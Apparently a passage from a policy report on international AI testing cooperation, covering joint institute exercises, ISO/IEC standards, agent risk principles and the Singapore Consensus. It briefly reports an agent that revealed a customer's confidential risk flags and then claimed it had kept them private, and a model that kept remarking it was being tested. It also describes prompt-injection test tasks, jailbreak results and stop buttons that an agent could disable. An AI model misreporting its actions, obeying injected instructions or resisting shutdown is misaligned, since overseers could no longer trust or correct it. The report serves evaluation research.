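Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese tests, both in slightly different computing environments. Most of the other institutes took part by translating prompts and judging answers.

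On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Other languages usually scored somewhat below English but stayed within 10 to 15 points of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Privacy was an exception to the language pattern, as English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

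The human annotators and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user claimed to have a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

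Local law caused a different problem. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the answer the test designers wanted was wrong for that audience. The institutes would have to decide whose law applies before a common answer key could fix this.

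### The agent exercise

The third exercise tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

The 156 fraud and leakage tasks were of three types. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. The rest were ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, and most of the others came from public benchmarks.

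Translation was harder than before because the simulated tools were computer code. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and a technical fault could look like a safety result.

Across languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier multilingual exercise, even the weakest category scored higher than the best language did in this one. But an agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by breaking down on a harmless but vaguely worded one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some execution failure. The institutes had also changed the models and the subject matter between the two exercises, so the size of the drop means little.

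The annotators disagreed about what was safe. Some were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, or whether unblocking a website is always harmful. In unclear cases, some forced a pass or fail and others chose "not applicable". One judge model's ratings differed from the human ratings on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23–41%. In a typical dispute, the agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partial compliance, while a judge model sometimes passed it because it had not finished the task.

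France's institute tried to improve the judging. The original instructions required the judge to identify the type of task before scoring it. The testers already knew the type, so the French team wrote a version without this step.

Three members, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking tests on the same two models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also describes the office's part. The tests used 40 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. All three members began with the same settings, which allowed ten attempts at each puzzle and set a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). Each then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most, and doubling the token limit made almost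 no difference.

One model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving them in some attempts and failing in others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. An institute that tried each puzzle only once could have got a noticeably different score by luck. The multilingual exercise and the fraud and leakage tests used a single run for each combination of model and language, so small differences between languages in those results should carry little weight.

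The published accounts also disagree about which of two models got worse as the *temperature* (a setting for how random a model's output is) rose. In the full report by Seah and colleagues, model E got worse and model F hardly changed. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary of the same work, reverses the labels. The full report is consistent across its separate analyses, so the summary is probably wrong. Outsiders can't rerun the test to check, because the institutes did not name the models.

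### Korea and Singapore test for data leaks

During the agent exercise, staff noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Korean and Singaporean institutes followed up with their own test. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described it, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), gives the full results.

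Each institute designed six everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight. Both then ran all 12 tasks ten times on each of the same three models, for a total of 360 runs per institute. They scored separately whether the agent did the job and whether it protected the data, using specific yes-or-no questions such as whether an email contained a password. Each institute built its own testing software, partly to see whether the results would match, whereas Singapore ran nearly everything in the multilingual exercise.

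In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asked the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed the task in all ten attempts but had a safety failure in every one. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private.

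The institutes counted a run as a full success only if the agent met every requirement for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Full successes in Singapore's runs | Full successes in Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
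| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, but on this measure five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. With about 60 runs on each side, chance alone could easily produce gaps of ten points. Only the 23-point gap for Model B on Singapore's tasks is hard to explain by chance. Model B's safety record on those tasks was almost perfect in both countries, so the gap comes from how often it completed them correctly.

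The institutes disagreed more on correctness alone. On the Korean tasks, Model B ranked first in Singapore's runs and Model A in Korea's. Part of this difference may come from how the institutes counted runs. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs of the Korean tasks because they hit a length limit, while Korea left out none. For Model C, Singapore reported 34 fully correct runs out of 52 (65%) and Korea 30 out of 60 (50%). If Singapore had counted its eight excluded Model C runs as failures, its figure would have been 57%, less than half as far from Korea's.

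In 2026, Singapore's institute also ran a red teaming challenge, a looser format in which people try to make AI products misbehave in any way they can. The institute's short summary of its report, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), lists inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate multilingual protections among the main findings. The second finding is consistent with the weak jailbreak protection that the Network had measured outside English. Such a challenge can find failures that a fixed set of prompts would miss, but it does not produce scores that two institutes could compare.

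### Who was absent

No Chinese body appears in any of the participant lists or among the ten members listed in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. There is also no public record of a Chinese observer at an exercise. The U.S. Department of Commerce invited scientists from non-member governments to the Network's launch in November 2024, but did not name the countries. Even if a Chinese scientist attended the launch, that would not count as taking part in a test.

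The Network tested models in Mandarin in both of its larger exercises and in Hong Kong Cantonese in one of them, relying on staff outside China. A Chinese institute could have supplied annotators who knew how people in China would read an answer and what Chinese law allows.

There is no known test run jointly by a Chinese and a Western government body outside the Network. Joint testing is therefore at level 3 among the Network's members, while the US and Chinese governments have no known joint output. Any exchange of testing practice between the two governments is a matter for their official talks, which a later section covers.

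The United States co-led the pilot and was the Network's first chair, so its absence from the next two exercises is more surprising. The hacking tests still used code from the US institute, which had published its own version of Cybench.

None of the institutes has given a reason for the American absence. The change of administration in January 2025 fits the timing better than the institute's new remit, which dates from June 2025. The remit cannot explain why the Americans missed the multilingual exercise, because the other members had already presented it in February. In the June directive, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to concentrate on the security of AI systems and on voluntary standards. NIST has since described CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values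 and countering "authoritarian influence", which makes an invitation to China unlikely.

The United States stayed in the Network after it stopped joining the tests, and it continued to help write guidance on how others should test. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the United States among those at the directors' meeting in July 2025, and CAISI hosted the workshops in San Diego that December.

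The Network as a whole also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, a change highlighted in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) attributed the change to the group's priority on the science of measurement. In May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, as ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported.

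The new name did not change the focus of the tests, since the members had put method ahead of safety results from the pilot onwards. The frequency of testing changed more clearly. The members finished three exercises in about nine months before the renaming. When UK AISI reported on the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it announced the guidance published as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and essays by three of the institutes, but no fourth exercise. The members may have needed time to write up what they had learned. They intend to work on agents next, which could lead them to resume joint tests.

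### Whether a list led to the tests

The Seoul summit may have led to joint testing that would not otherwise have happened. According to CSIS, then US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the plan for a network of institutes at the summit. The first joint test began five months later. The multilingual exercise then produced a shared set of prompts that any tester can download, as the Seoul statement of intent had proposed.

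The institutes' own mandates and agreements explain much of the rest. The UK and US signed their memorandum before the Seoul statement, so their institutes would very probably have tested models together anyway. The teams also relied on public benchmarks and their existing software. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the Network's launch, it listed more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content but no separate money for joint tests, so the institutes presumably paid for the staff time themselves.

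The lists had little visible influence on what the institutes tested. Ministers in Seoul were concerned about severe risks, yet the exercises covered school mathematics, copyright, fraud and leaked passwords. Only the hacking puzzles came close to those risks. Seah and colleagues say they chose fraud and data leaks after reviewing research on agents and common real-world risks, and the choice of languages depended on who worked at the institutes.

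An added effect is most plausible in the larger exercises. Without the Network, Kenyan officials probably would not have written fraud tasks for a test run in Singapore, nor would Canadians have judged answers in Cantonese. The Network also gave its members deadlines. They had the pilot ready for the Network's launch in San Francisco, the multilingual results for the Paris summit and the first agent results for a meeting in Vancouver. The Network probably contributed to the Korea–Singapore test as well, since that test grew out of the agent exercise. Part of the credit for this work belongs to the Seoul statement, because the founders built the Network on it.

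## Shared evaluation standards and common safety practices

The joint tests improved methods mainly for the institutes that ran them. Writing methods down can make them available to other testers, and several lists of proposed cooperation areas call for this. Ministers in Seoul planned to collaborate on safety testing guidelines, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus names risk-management standards as an area of mutual interest.

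A *formal standard* is a text that a recognised standards body adopts through a fixed procedure in which its members vote. A *shared benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that several testers use to compare results. A *guidance document* recommends a way of working, and its writers can publish it as soon as they agree. People from different countries can write any of these together, so each can be a joint output (level 3 on the scale in the first section).

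Similar rules in different jurisdictions are not a joint output. If China and the EU each require companies to build an emergency stop into AI systems, a company that sells in both places may be able to satisfy both rules with one mechanism. But the two governments may never have discussed the requirement, and both may have borrowed an old idea from machine safety.

### How the ISO/IEC committee makes a standard

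The main formal standards on AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, more than five years before the first list. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 voting members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, with 40 documents published and 61 in progress. The chair is American, a Chinese convenor runs the working group on computational approaches, and two British convenors run the joint group on testing.

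The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation, while the Chinese member is a government agency. Many of the experts work for companies or universities. Cooperation in SC 42 therefore doesn't raise the grade for the US and Chinese governments.

A standard begins as a proposal with a draft outline and a nominated editor, and the national members vote on whether to develop it. At Versailles in October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) requested a twelve-week ballot on a standard format for describing machine learning models. It supported a Chinese engineer, Wanzhong Ma, as editor and planned to assign the project to its data working group, which has an American convenor. A year later, the committee listed model descriptions among its new areas of work.

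After a successful ballot, experts in the working group write the text and deal with comments from the national members. The members vote again on the final draft, and ISO and IEC then publish it. For subjects that are still changing quickly, ISO and IEC can issue a *technical specification*, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. The documents on AI testing described below are all technical specifications.

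The standards process is slow. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a ballot on a proposal about the "verification and validation analysis" of AI systems, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final text of a specification with that title on 6 February 2026, almost four years later. The project began a year and a half before the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have resulted from a list of proposed areas for cooperation.

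A standard published soon after a list of proposed areas for cooperation may not have resulted from it. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, came out in December 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, but SC 42 had approved the project in October 2020.

### The standards on testing

SC 42 is developing a series on AI testing under the number 42119. Four of its parts show how far the work has come.

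| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Applying existing software-testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered April 2025, still in preparation |
| 8 | Testing systems that generate text | Proposal ballot closed June 2025, working draft by June 2026 |

ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, a 34-page document of requirements and guidance. Testers choose techniques, mostly from an older series of software standards, to match the risks of a particular AI system. Two testers who judge those risks differently could both follow Part 2 and run quite different tests.

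Part 3 covers checking a system by mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. Part 7 covers red teaming. ISO/IEC (2025) describe it as guidance for any type of AI, including terminology, possible lines of attack and how to plan an exercise. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists it under the joint testing group.

Part 8 is closest to what the AI safety institutes do. Singapore presented it in April 2026, when it hosted SC 42's plenary meeting with delegates from more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. Calling it a standard was premature, since ISO/IEC still recorded it as only a working group's draft two months later.

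The ISO/IEC proposal, which the British standards body BSI opened for public comment, covers both benchmarks and red teaming. It is meant to make results reproducible and comparable, but it explicitly leaves out quantitative details such as the minimum number of prompts. Because Part 8 would only offer guidance on what testers should consider, it would not have prevented the gap between the American and Singaporean mathematics scores in the Network's pilot, though its advice on documentation might have helped the institutes find the cause sooner.

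AI testing in general is at level 3 for the national standards bodies, because the American and Chinese members both belong to the committee that adopted Part 2. The grade is provisional because the American and Chinese contributions to the text may have been small. ISO's public records don't name the experts who wrote it, and the convenors of the testing group are British.

Part 8 has a clearer connection with the lists. The proposal cites the Network's tests of November 2024 and February 2025 as existing practice, along with Japanese guidance on red teaming and the British and Singaporean institutes' testing software. The Network's founders had built on the Seoul statement, so one can trace the draft standard back to a government list. The draft also gives Chinese experts a chance to shape a method developed in a network that did not include them. But the press release emphasises Singapore's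 domestic testing tools, and according to the proposal, industry was asking for a standard anyway. The lists probably supplied some of Part 8's material but were not the reason it was written.

### Severe risks and ordinary quality

The severe risks on the lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The proposal for Part 8 instead names false statements, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data, and it treats safety as part of quality. It covers only text-to-text systems and limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. An institute testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would find general advice on running the test, but no questions to ask and no level of ability that should cause concern.

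The committee's other publications from 2025 cover the effects of AI systems on people, the auditing of AI management, data quality, explainability and environmental impact. These are useful to a bank or a hospital that buys AI. SC 42 has started work on reporting AI incidents, which is close to an item in the Seoul statement of intent. In its long-term plans, however, the group on computational approaches puts a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

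Secrecy partly explains the gap. Realistic test questions about weapons in a published standard would give useful information to people who want to build such weapons, and governments would not want to reveal to a rival what their own specialists know. Standards also need agreement among 49 national members, most of which have no company building the most advanced models, and this probably favours subjects that matter to ordinary users of AI.

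### Benchmarks and guidance from smaller groups

The Network's guidance on automated evaluation took much less time to produce than an ISO specification. Its members held workshops in December 2025 and had published the guidance by July 2026. The guidance addresses testers' daily problems, such as choosing benchmarks and debugging test runs, more directly than Part 2 does. But China is not a member, so Chinese evaluators could use the guidance but had no say in writing it.

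Industry groups have also produced shared tests. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI hardware and software, released AILuminate in December 2024 with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation as a partner. It rates chatbots by their answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including weapons capable of mass harm. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva published two documents on testing the security of generative AI, with contributors from American and Chinese companies, including Nvidia and Ant Group. The academy calls these documents standards, but unlike SC 42's standards, they did not go through a vote of national members. They reach level 3 as cooperation between companies.

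Software can spread a testing method faster than a document can. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one AI agent to build realistic situations and test another model in them. Other models then score the transcripts, and people review the most worrying cases. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic used Petri in a joint evaluation with OpenAI, and that the UK institute used it in its own testing. Its use extends beyond Anthropic, but only to American and British organisations, and the initiative came from a company.

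### Ten principles for AI agents

American and Chinese contributors cooperated more directly on the Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management, which came out with the 2026 Singapore Consensus after a meeting of scientists in May. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents:

- **Design:** give an agent only the access it needs (least privilege), make it identifiable and keep records of its actions.
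- **Testing:** set conditions for its release, prepare it for attacks and check what happens when several agents interact.
- **Operation:** watch for changes in its behaviour, keep the power to stop it, make its decisions understandable and have people approve important actions.

For each principle, the Companion Report describes government rules and gives examples from companies. It also assigns tasks to the organisations that build, use or host an agent, so it counts as joint guidance rather than another list of priorities. It puts agent risk management at level 3 among scientists and company researchers from the two countries, but not between their governments.

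Most of the similarities that Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers describe arose separately. They treat a principle as a point of convergence when several developers or authorities have adopted it independently. Because they looked for examples of each principle, their findings show that some companies follow it but not how many do not. Much of the evidence about companies comes from the companies' own documentation. The writers call their findings exploratory.

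### How specific the agreement is

Least privilege is one of the most widely supported principles. An agent that books business trips, for example, needs access to a calendar and a booking site but not to the payroll. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot interfere with their means of doing so. The report compares rules from four jurisdictions, but it does not cite relevant rules from all four for either principle.

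| Jurisdiction | Least privilege | Interruptibility |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several levels of trust, depending on how an agent is used | None cited |
| China | Limited scope of action, regular review of permissions, no administrator rights | "Circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations |
| Singapore | Limits on the tools available to each agent | Emergency stops that run separately from the agent |
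| European Union | None cited | A stop button for high-risk systems |

Everyone cited accepts the principle of least privilege, that an agent should have no more access than its task requires. They leave open who decides what a task requires and how often to adjust the permissions. China's industry ministry is the most specific because it bans administrator rights, a rule a tester can check with a yes or no. The American text, from NIST and CAISI, describes levels of trust but not a minimum that every agent has to meet.

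Companies go into more detail. Anthropic restricts both the files an agent can change and its network access, because a compromised agent with unrestricted access to one could use it to bypass the restriction on the other. OpenAI switches off network access by default for its Codex agents and lets them edit files only in the current workspace. Huawei's cloud business warns users of the open-source agent OpenClaw that if they run it directly on their computer, an attacker who takes over the agent gains control of the whole machine.

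Alibaba has also worked with two American companies, Cisco and Okta, on a technical framework for authorising what AI agents do. They wrote it as a set of drafts for the body that sets internet standards. The Companion Report does not connect this work with any list of proposed areas for cooperation.

The cited rules require that a person be able to stop an AI system, but they differ on which systems this covers. The EU's AI Act applies the requirement to a legal category of high-risk uses, while the Chinese framework applies it to highly autonomous operations. A simple office agent might fall outside both, and a highly autonomous agent in a low-risk business might have to be interruptible in China but not in the EU.

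Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers conclude that the three frameworks together require controls independent of the agent, but in the passages they cite, only Singapore's does. This matters because a stop button that an agent can disable would protect against a malfunction but not against an agent that resists being shut down. OpenAI and Huawei do address this problem, since OpenAI wants agents to be unable to prevent a user from shutting them down, and Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the functions that end a program.

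Reversing an agent's actions is harder than stopping it. A framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, calls for immediate rollback, and Google Cloud suggests grouping actions so that users can undo them together, but neither approach can recall an email that someone has already read. The report also gives no common limit for how quickly an agent must stop, so two institutes could test interruptibility and still disagree about which agents pass.

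### Agreement and evidence

Some principles rest on much more experience than others. For decades, security engineers have restricted access rights and kept logs, and developers can adapt the engineers' tools to agents. By contrast, the Companion Report describes many open problems with interactions between several agents and with the outside tools that agents rely on.

A common safety practice, such as requiring people to approve an agent's actions, can also work badly. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, told the US government that people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without looking. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. Rules that simply require human approval would not account for this change in how people supervise agents.

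The report mostly deals with agents that break down, fall under an attacker's control or serve a malicious user. It sets aside agents that work as their developers built them but effectively pursue harmful goals of their own. As with the ISO standards, the agreement is therefore weakest on some of the most serious risks.

### Whether standards are the easiest area

There are good reasons to expect quick results from standards. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, already has rules, staff and regular meetings that American and Chinese delegates attend. A shared testing vocabulary reveals few secrets, and companies in both countries want to sell abroad, which gives them a reason to support common standards. Bucknall and colleagues also list shared protocols among the areas that may be best suited to cooperation between rivals.

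So far, finding a venue for the work and agreeing on general methods has been easy, but the verification and validation project took almost four years to reach a final draft. Singapore's proposal for generative AI left out fixed numbers from the start. A standard for dangerous capabilities would raise harder questions about what to measure and what to publish, and SC 42 has not shown that it can settle them.

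The lists also had less effect in SC 42 because its members already worked together easily. They were publishing standards together before Bletchley and would have continued without the later declarations. A smaller document that two organisations wrote only because of a list could represent more new cooperation than another part of a long-running series.

### Effects on how anyone tests a model

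So far, testing has influenced international documents more than the documents have influenced testing. Singapore's proposal draws on tests that the institutes had already run, and the Companion Report collects practices that companies had already described. Neither identifies a developer that changed a test because of an international document. Part 2 has been available only since November 2025 and the Companion Report since July 2026, so developers have had little time to make and report such changes.

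ISO/IEC 42001 has had more visible effects, and Singapore runs a national programme to promote its adoption and accredit certifiers. But the standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified by showing an auditor that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps its procedures up to date, without its model passing any particular test.

The best evidence that a standard had changed model testing would be two reports by the same developer, one from before it adopted the standard and one from after, with an explanation of what it had changed. Outsiders could then see whether, for example, the developer ran more attempts per task or disclosed settings it had previously withheld. A statement that its tests "align with" Part 2 would not be enough, because Part 2 is general enough to fit many tests that companies already ran.

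## Recurring scientific meetings and jointly written reports

Scientists from the United States, China and about ten other countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Each meeting led to an edition of the Singapore Consensus. A new list of priorities counts only as a restatement on the five-level scale. The meetings would have had a further effect if participants had started joint projects, raised money or changed a policy because of them.

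### How scientists write the Singapore Consensus

A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* before the scientists met (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on AI risks, and on other lists of research priorities, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and NIST. It sent the draft to all participants, more than 100 people discussed it on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025) announced the result on 8 May.

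This method favours subjects that are already on other lists. If an area appears in the Consensus, many researchers probably valued it before the meeting, so its inclusion is weak evidence of what the meeting changed.

Some of those involved mainly wanted to show agreement. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a member of the committee, told Euronews that the Paris summit in February 2025 had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The organisers also wanted the document to "spur international research collaboration", as they wrote on the Singapore Conference on AI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

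### What changed in a year

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Large Chinese AI companies among the contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
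| US federal agencies among the contributors | None | None |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which ran the secretariat, explains on its page *International Scientific Exchange 2026* that the second meeting was meant to update the priorities after a year of rapid change. (IMDA also counts 17 May, the day before the main conference.)

The largest structural change concerns societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that prevention misses. In 2025 it was a short passage at the end of the chapter on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. The new chapter's material on tracing AI-generated content and tracking AI hardware moved from the 2025 chapter on control. Its section on the rules and institutions that AI agents will need is newer.

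The 2026 edition also lists three priorities that became more urgent during the year. The first is misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and help with biological weapons. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The contributors put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is AI behaviour that undermines human control or testing. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, could not reliably tell from its results whether one of Anthropic's Claude models was aligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

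All three priorities were prompted by new models and incidents, and none follows from a project that began because of the 2025 list. The edition opens most of its topics with an "update" on research in general, but these updates do not report what became of the 2025 agenda. They do not compare funding or the number of projects with the year before, so a reader cannot tell whether an area received more attention after it was listed. The executive summary, introduction and conclusion do not name any joint project that began because of the first edition.

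### Three areas from one edition to the next

The same pattern appears in individual areas, such as secure evaluation infrastructure, which would let outside auditors test a model thoroughly without being able to copy it. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that such systems were known to be possible, but that researchers still had to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and engineers still had to build the systems. The 2026 edition repeats most of this passage with small changes. It adds that academics now agree more firmly that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and that companies have not implemented much of what is already possible. It mentions no infrastructure that organisations in two countries built or used together.

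The passage on hardware-enabled mechanisms changed more between 2025 and 2026. These are tools built into AI chips or servers that can show who is running what, where and on what scale. The 2025 passage dealt mainly with companies that rent out computing power and want to know what their customers are doing. It also suggested that the hardware could block a job that failed an authentication check. The 2026 passage leaves out blocking and focuses on hardware that would produce statements a regulator or another party to an international agreement could trust, without revealing commercial secrets.

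The 2026 text also explicitly calls these mechanisms an area of mutual interest, unlike the 2025 passages about them. Rival states may accept a chip that proves something more readily than one that can stop their work, so the proposal has arguably improved. But the remaining tasks are the same in both editions. The tools still have to be made efficient and integrated into computing infrastructure.

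Both editions compare shared incident reporting to the way aircraft manufacturers pool accident data even though they compete. The 2026 edition moves the subject to the new chapter on resilience and lists it among the priorities that matter for every type of risk. Its example is Anthropic's account of how it detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude in September 2025. That account is useful, but it is one company reporting on its own product, not a shared system. In their conclusion, the contributors ask policymakers to establish more reporting infrastructure.

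The two editions therefore support only level 1 for each of these areas. Evidence of joint work would have to come from other sources, such as the incident-reporting project that the ISO/IEC committee has begun.

A topic can also become less prominent on a list while joint work on it increases. Metrology, the science of measurement, had its own section in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 one. Between the two editions, the Network put "measurement" in its name and published guidance on making test results comparable. Judging by the space each edition gave to metrology would have wrongly suggested that joint work on it was declining.

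### Who contributes

The 2026 contributors came from more of the organisations that would have to act on the priorities. In 2025, the contributors from mainland China worked mostly at universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab. In 2026, contributors also came from four large Chinese companies. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and the head of Shanghai AI Lab, Zhou Bowen, joined the steering committee.

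Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and of the EU AI Office contributed to both editions. Neither edition lists a contributor from the US federal government. Euronews reported that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, attended the first meeting, but the only American official among the first edition's contributors worked for New York City's technology office. No American officials were listed in 2026. The American contributors came from companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

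The Consensus offers only limited evidence about the two governments. A contributor from a Chinese state institute speaks as an individual but can still report the discussion to colleagues who advise a ministry. An American company employee or professor would have to reach the government some other way.

All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined the steering committee in 2026, but only about 20 of the 94 contributors listed that year outside the committees and the writing team had also contributed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Shanghai AI Lab are on both years' contributor lists, as are the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office. Apart from committee members, nobody who represented these organisations in 2025 did so again in 2026.

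Organisations may have had good reasons for this. The second meeting spent more time on AI agents, and some people will have changed jobs. But personal trust between, say, an engineer in Shanghai and a tester in London needs repeated contact, which the meetings have so far provided mainly for the small group that runs them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a better example of sustained joint work. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments supported a shared review, led by Yoshua Bengio, of the science on AI risks. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Unlike the Singapore Consensus, which proposes research, the report assesses evidence.

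Independent experts write the report. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers to comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to include. A government that backs the report therefore supports the process without having to agree with every finding, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

Song and colleagues counted 33 governments behind the report in 2025, and Casper and Mindermann counted 29 in 2026. Most of the drop seems to come from a change in the counting rule. The advisers to the first edition came from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, which makes 33. The later figure covers only national governments, so the comparable change is from 30 countries to 29.

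TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition, which Bengio confirmed, while China remained among the supporters. In 2025 both governments had nominated advisers to the same scientific review, one of the few pieces of technical work in which both had any part. China was absent from the Network's tests from the start.

Governments at Bletchley had named a shared understanding of the evidence as a common goal. The report is a joint output in that area, so cooperation among the experts who write it is graded level 3. The two governments get a lower grade because nominating an adviser is much less than writing the text. The added effect is easier to see here than for most joint work. Scientists had written surveys of AI risk before, but a review with advisers from some 30 governments would very probably not have happened without the summit.

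Much of the report's visible influence so far has been on other documents and meetings. The Singapore Consensus took its three original areas from the report, and IMDA cited the report's February 2026 findings on AI agents and misuse as a reason to revise the Consensus. Bengio, Mindermann and Casper helped write both texts, so agreement between the two does not come from separate groups.

Ministers have also discussed the report. At a panel on 20 February 2026, its senior adviser Lee Tiedrich relayed Bengio's point that evaluations have to work for different cultures. She asked Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, how a government could turn the science into usable tools, according to Teo's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The report cannot be credited with the idea of making evaluations work across cultures, because the Network had presented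 its tests in ten languages a year earlier.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller and focus more on catastrophic risks. Participants began with red lines at Ditchley Park in 2023 and in Beijing in 2024, then turned to enforcement in Venice that September. They returned to red lines in Shanghai in 2025, and in London in 2026 they asked states to act together against misuse.

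The dialogues have produced few direct results apart from the statements. No meeting is known to have set up an experiment or a standing technical working group. The closest thing to a research result is the paper on cooperation between rivals by Bucknall and colleagues, which refers to the Venice meeting. None of its authors listed a Chinese institution, so the analysis came from only one side of the dialogue.

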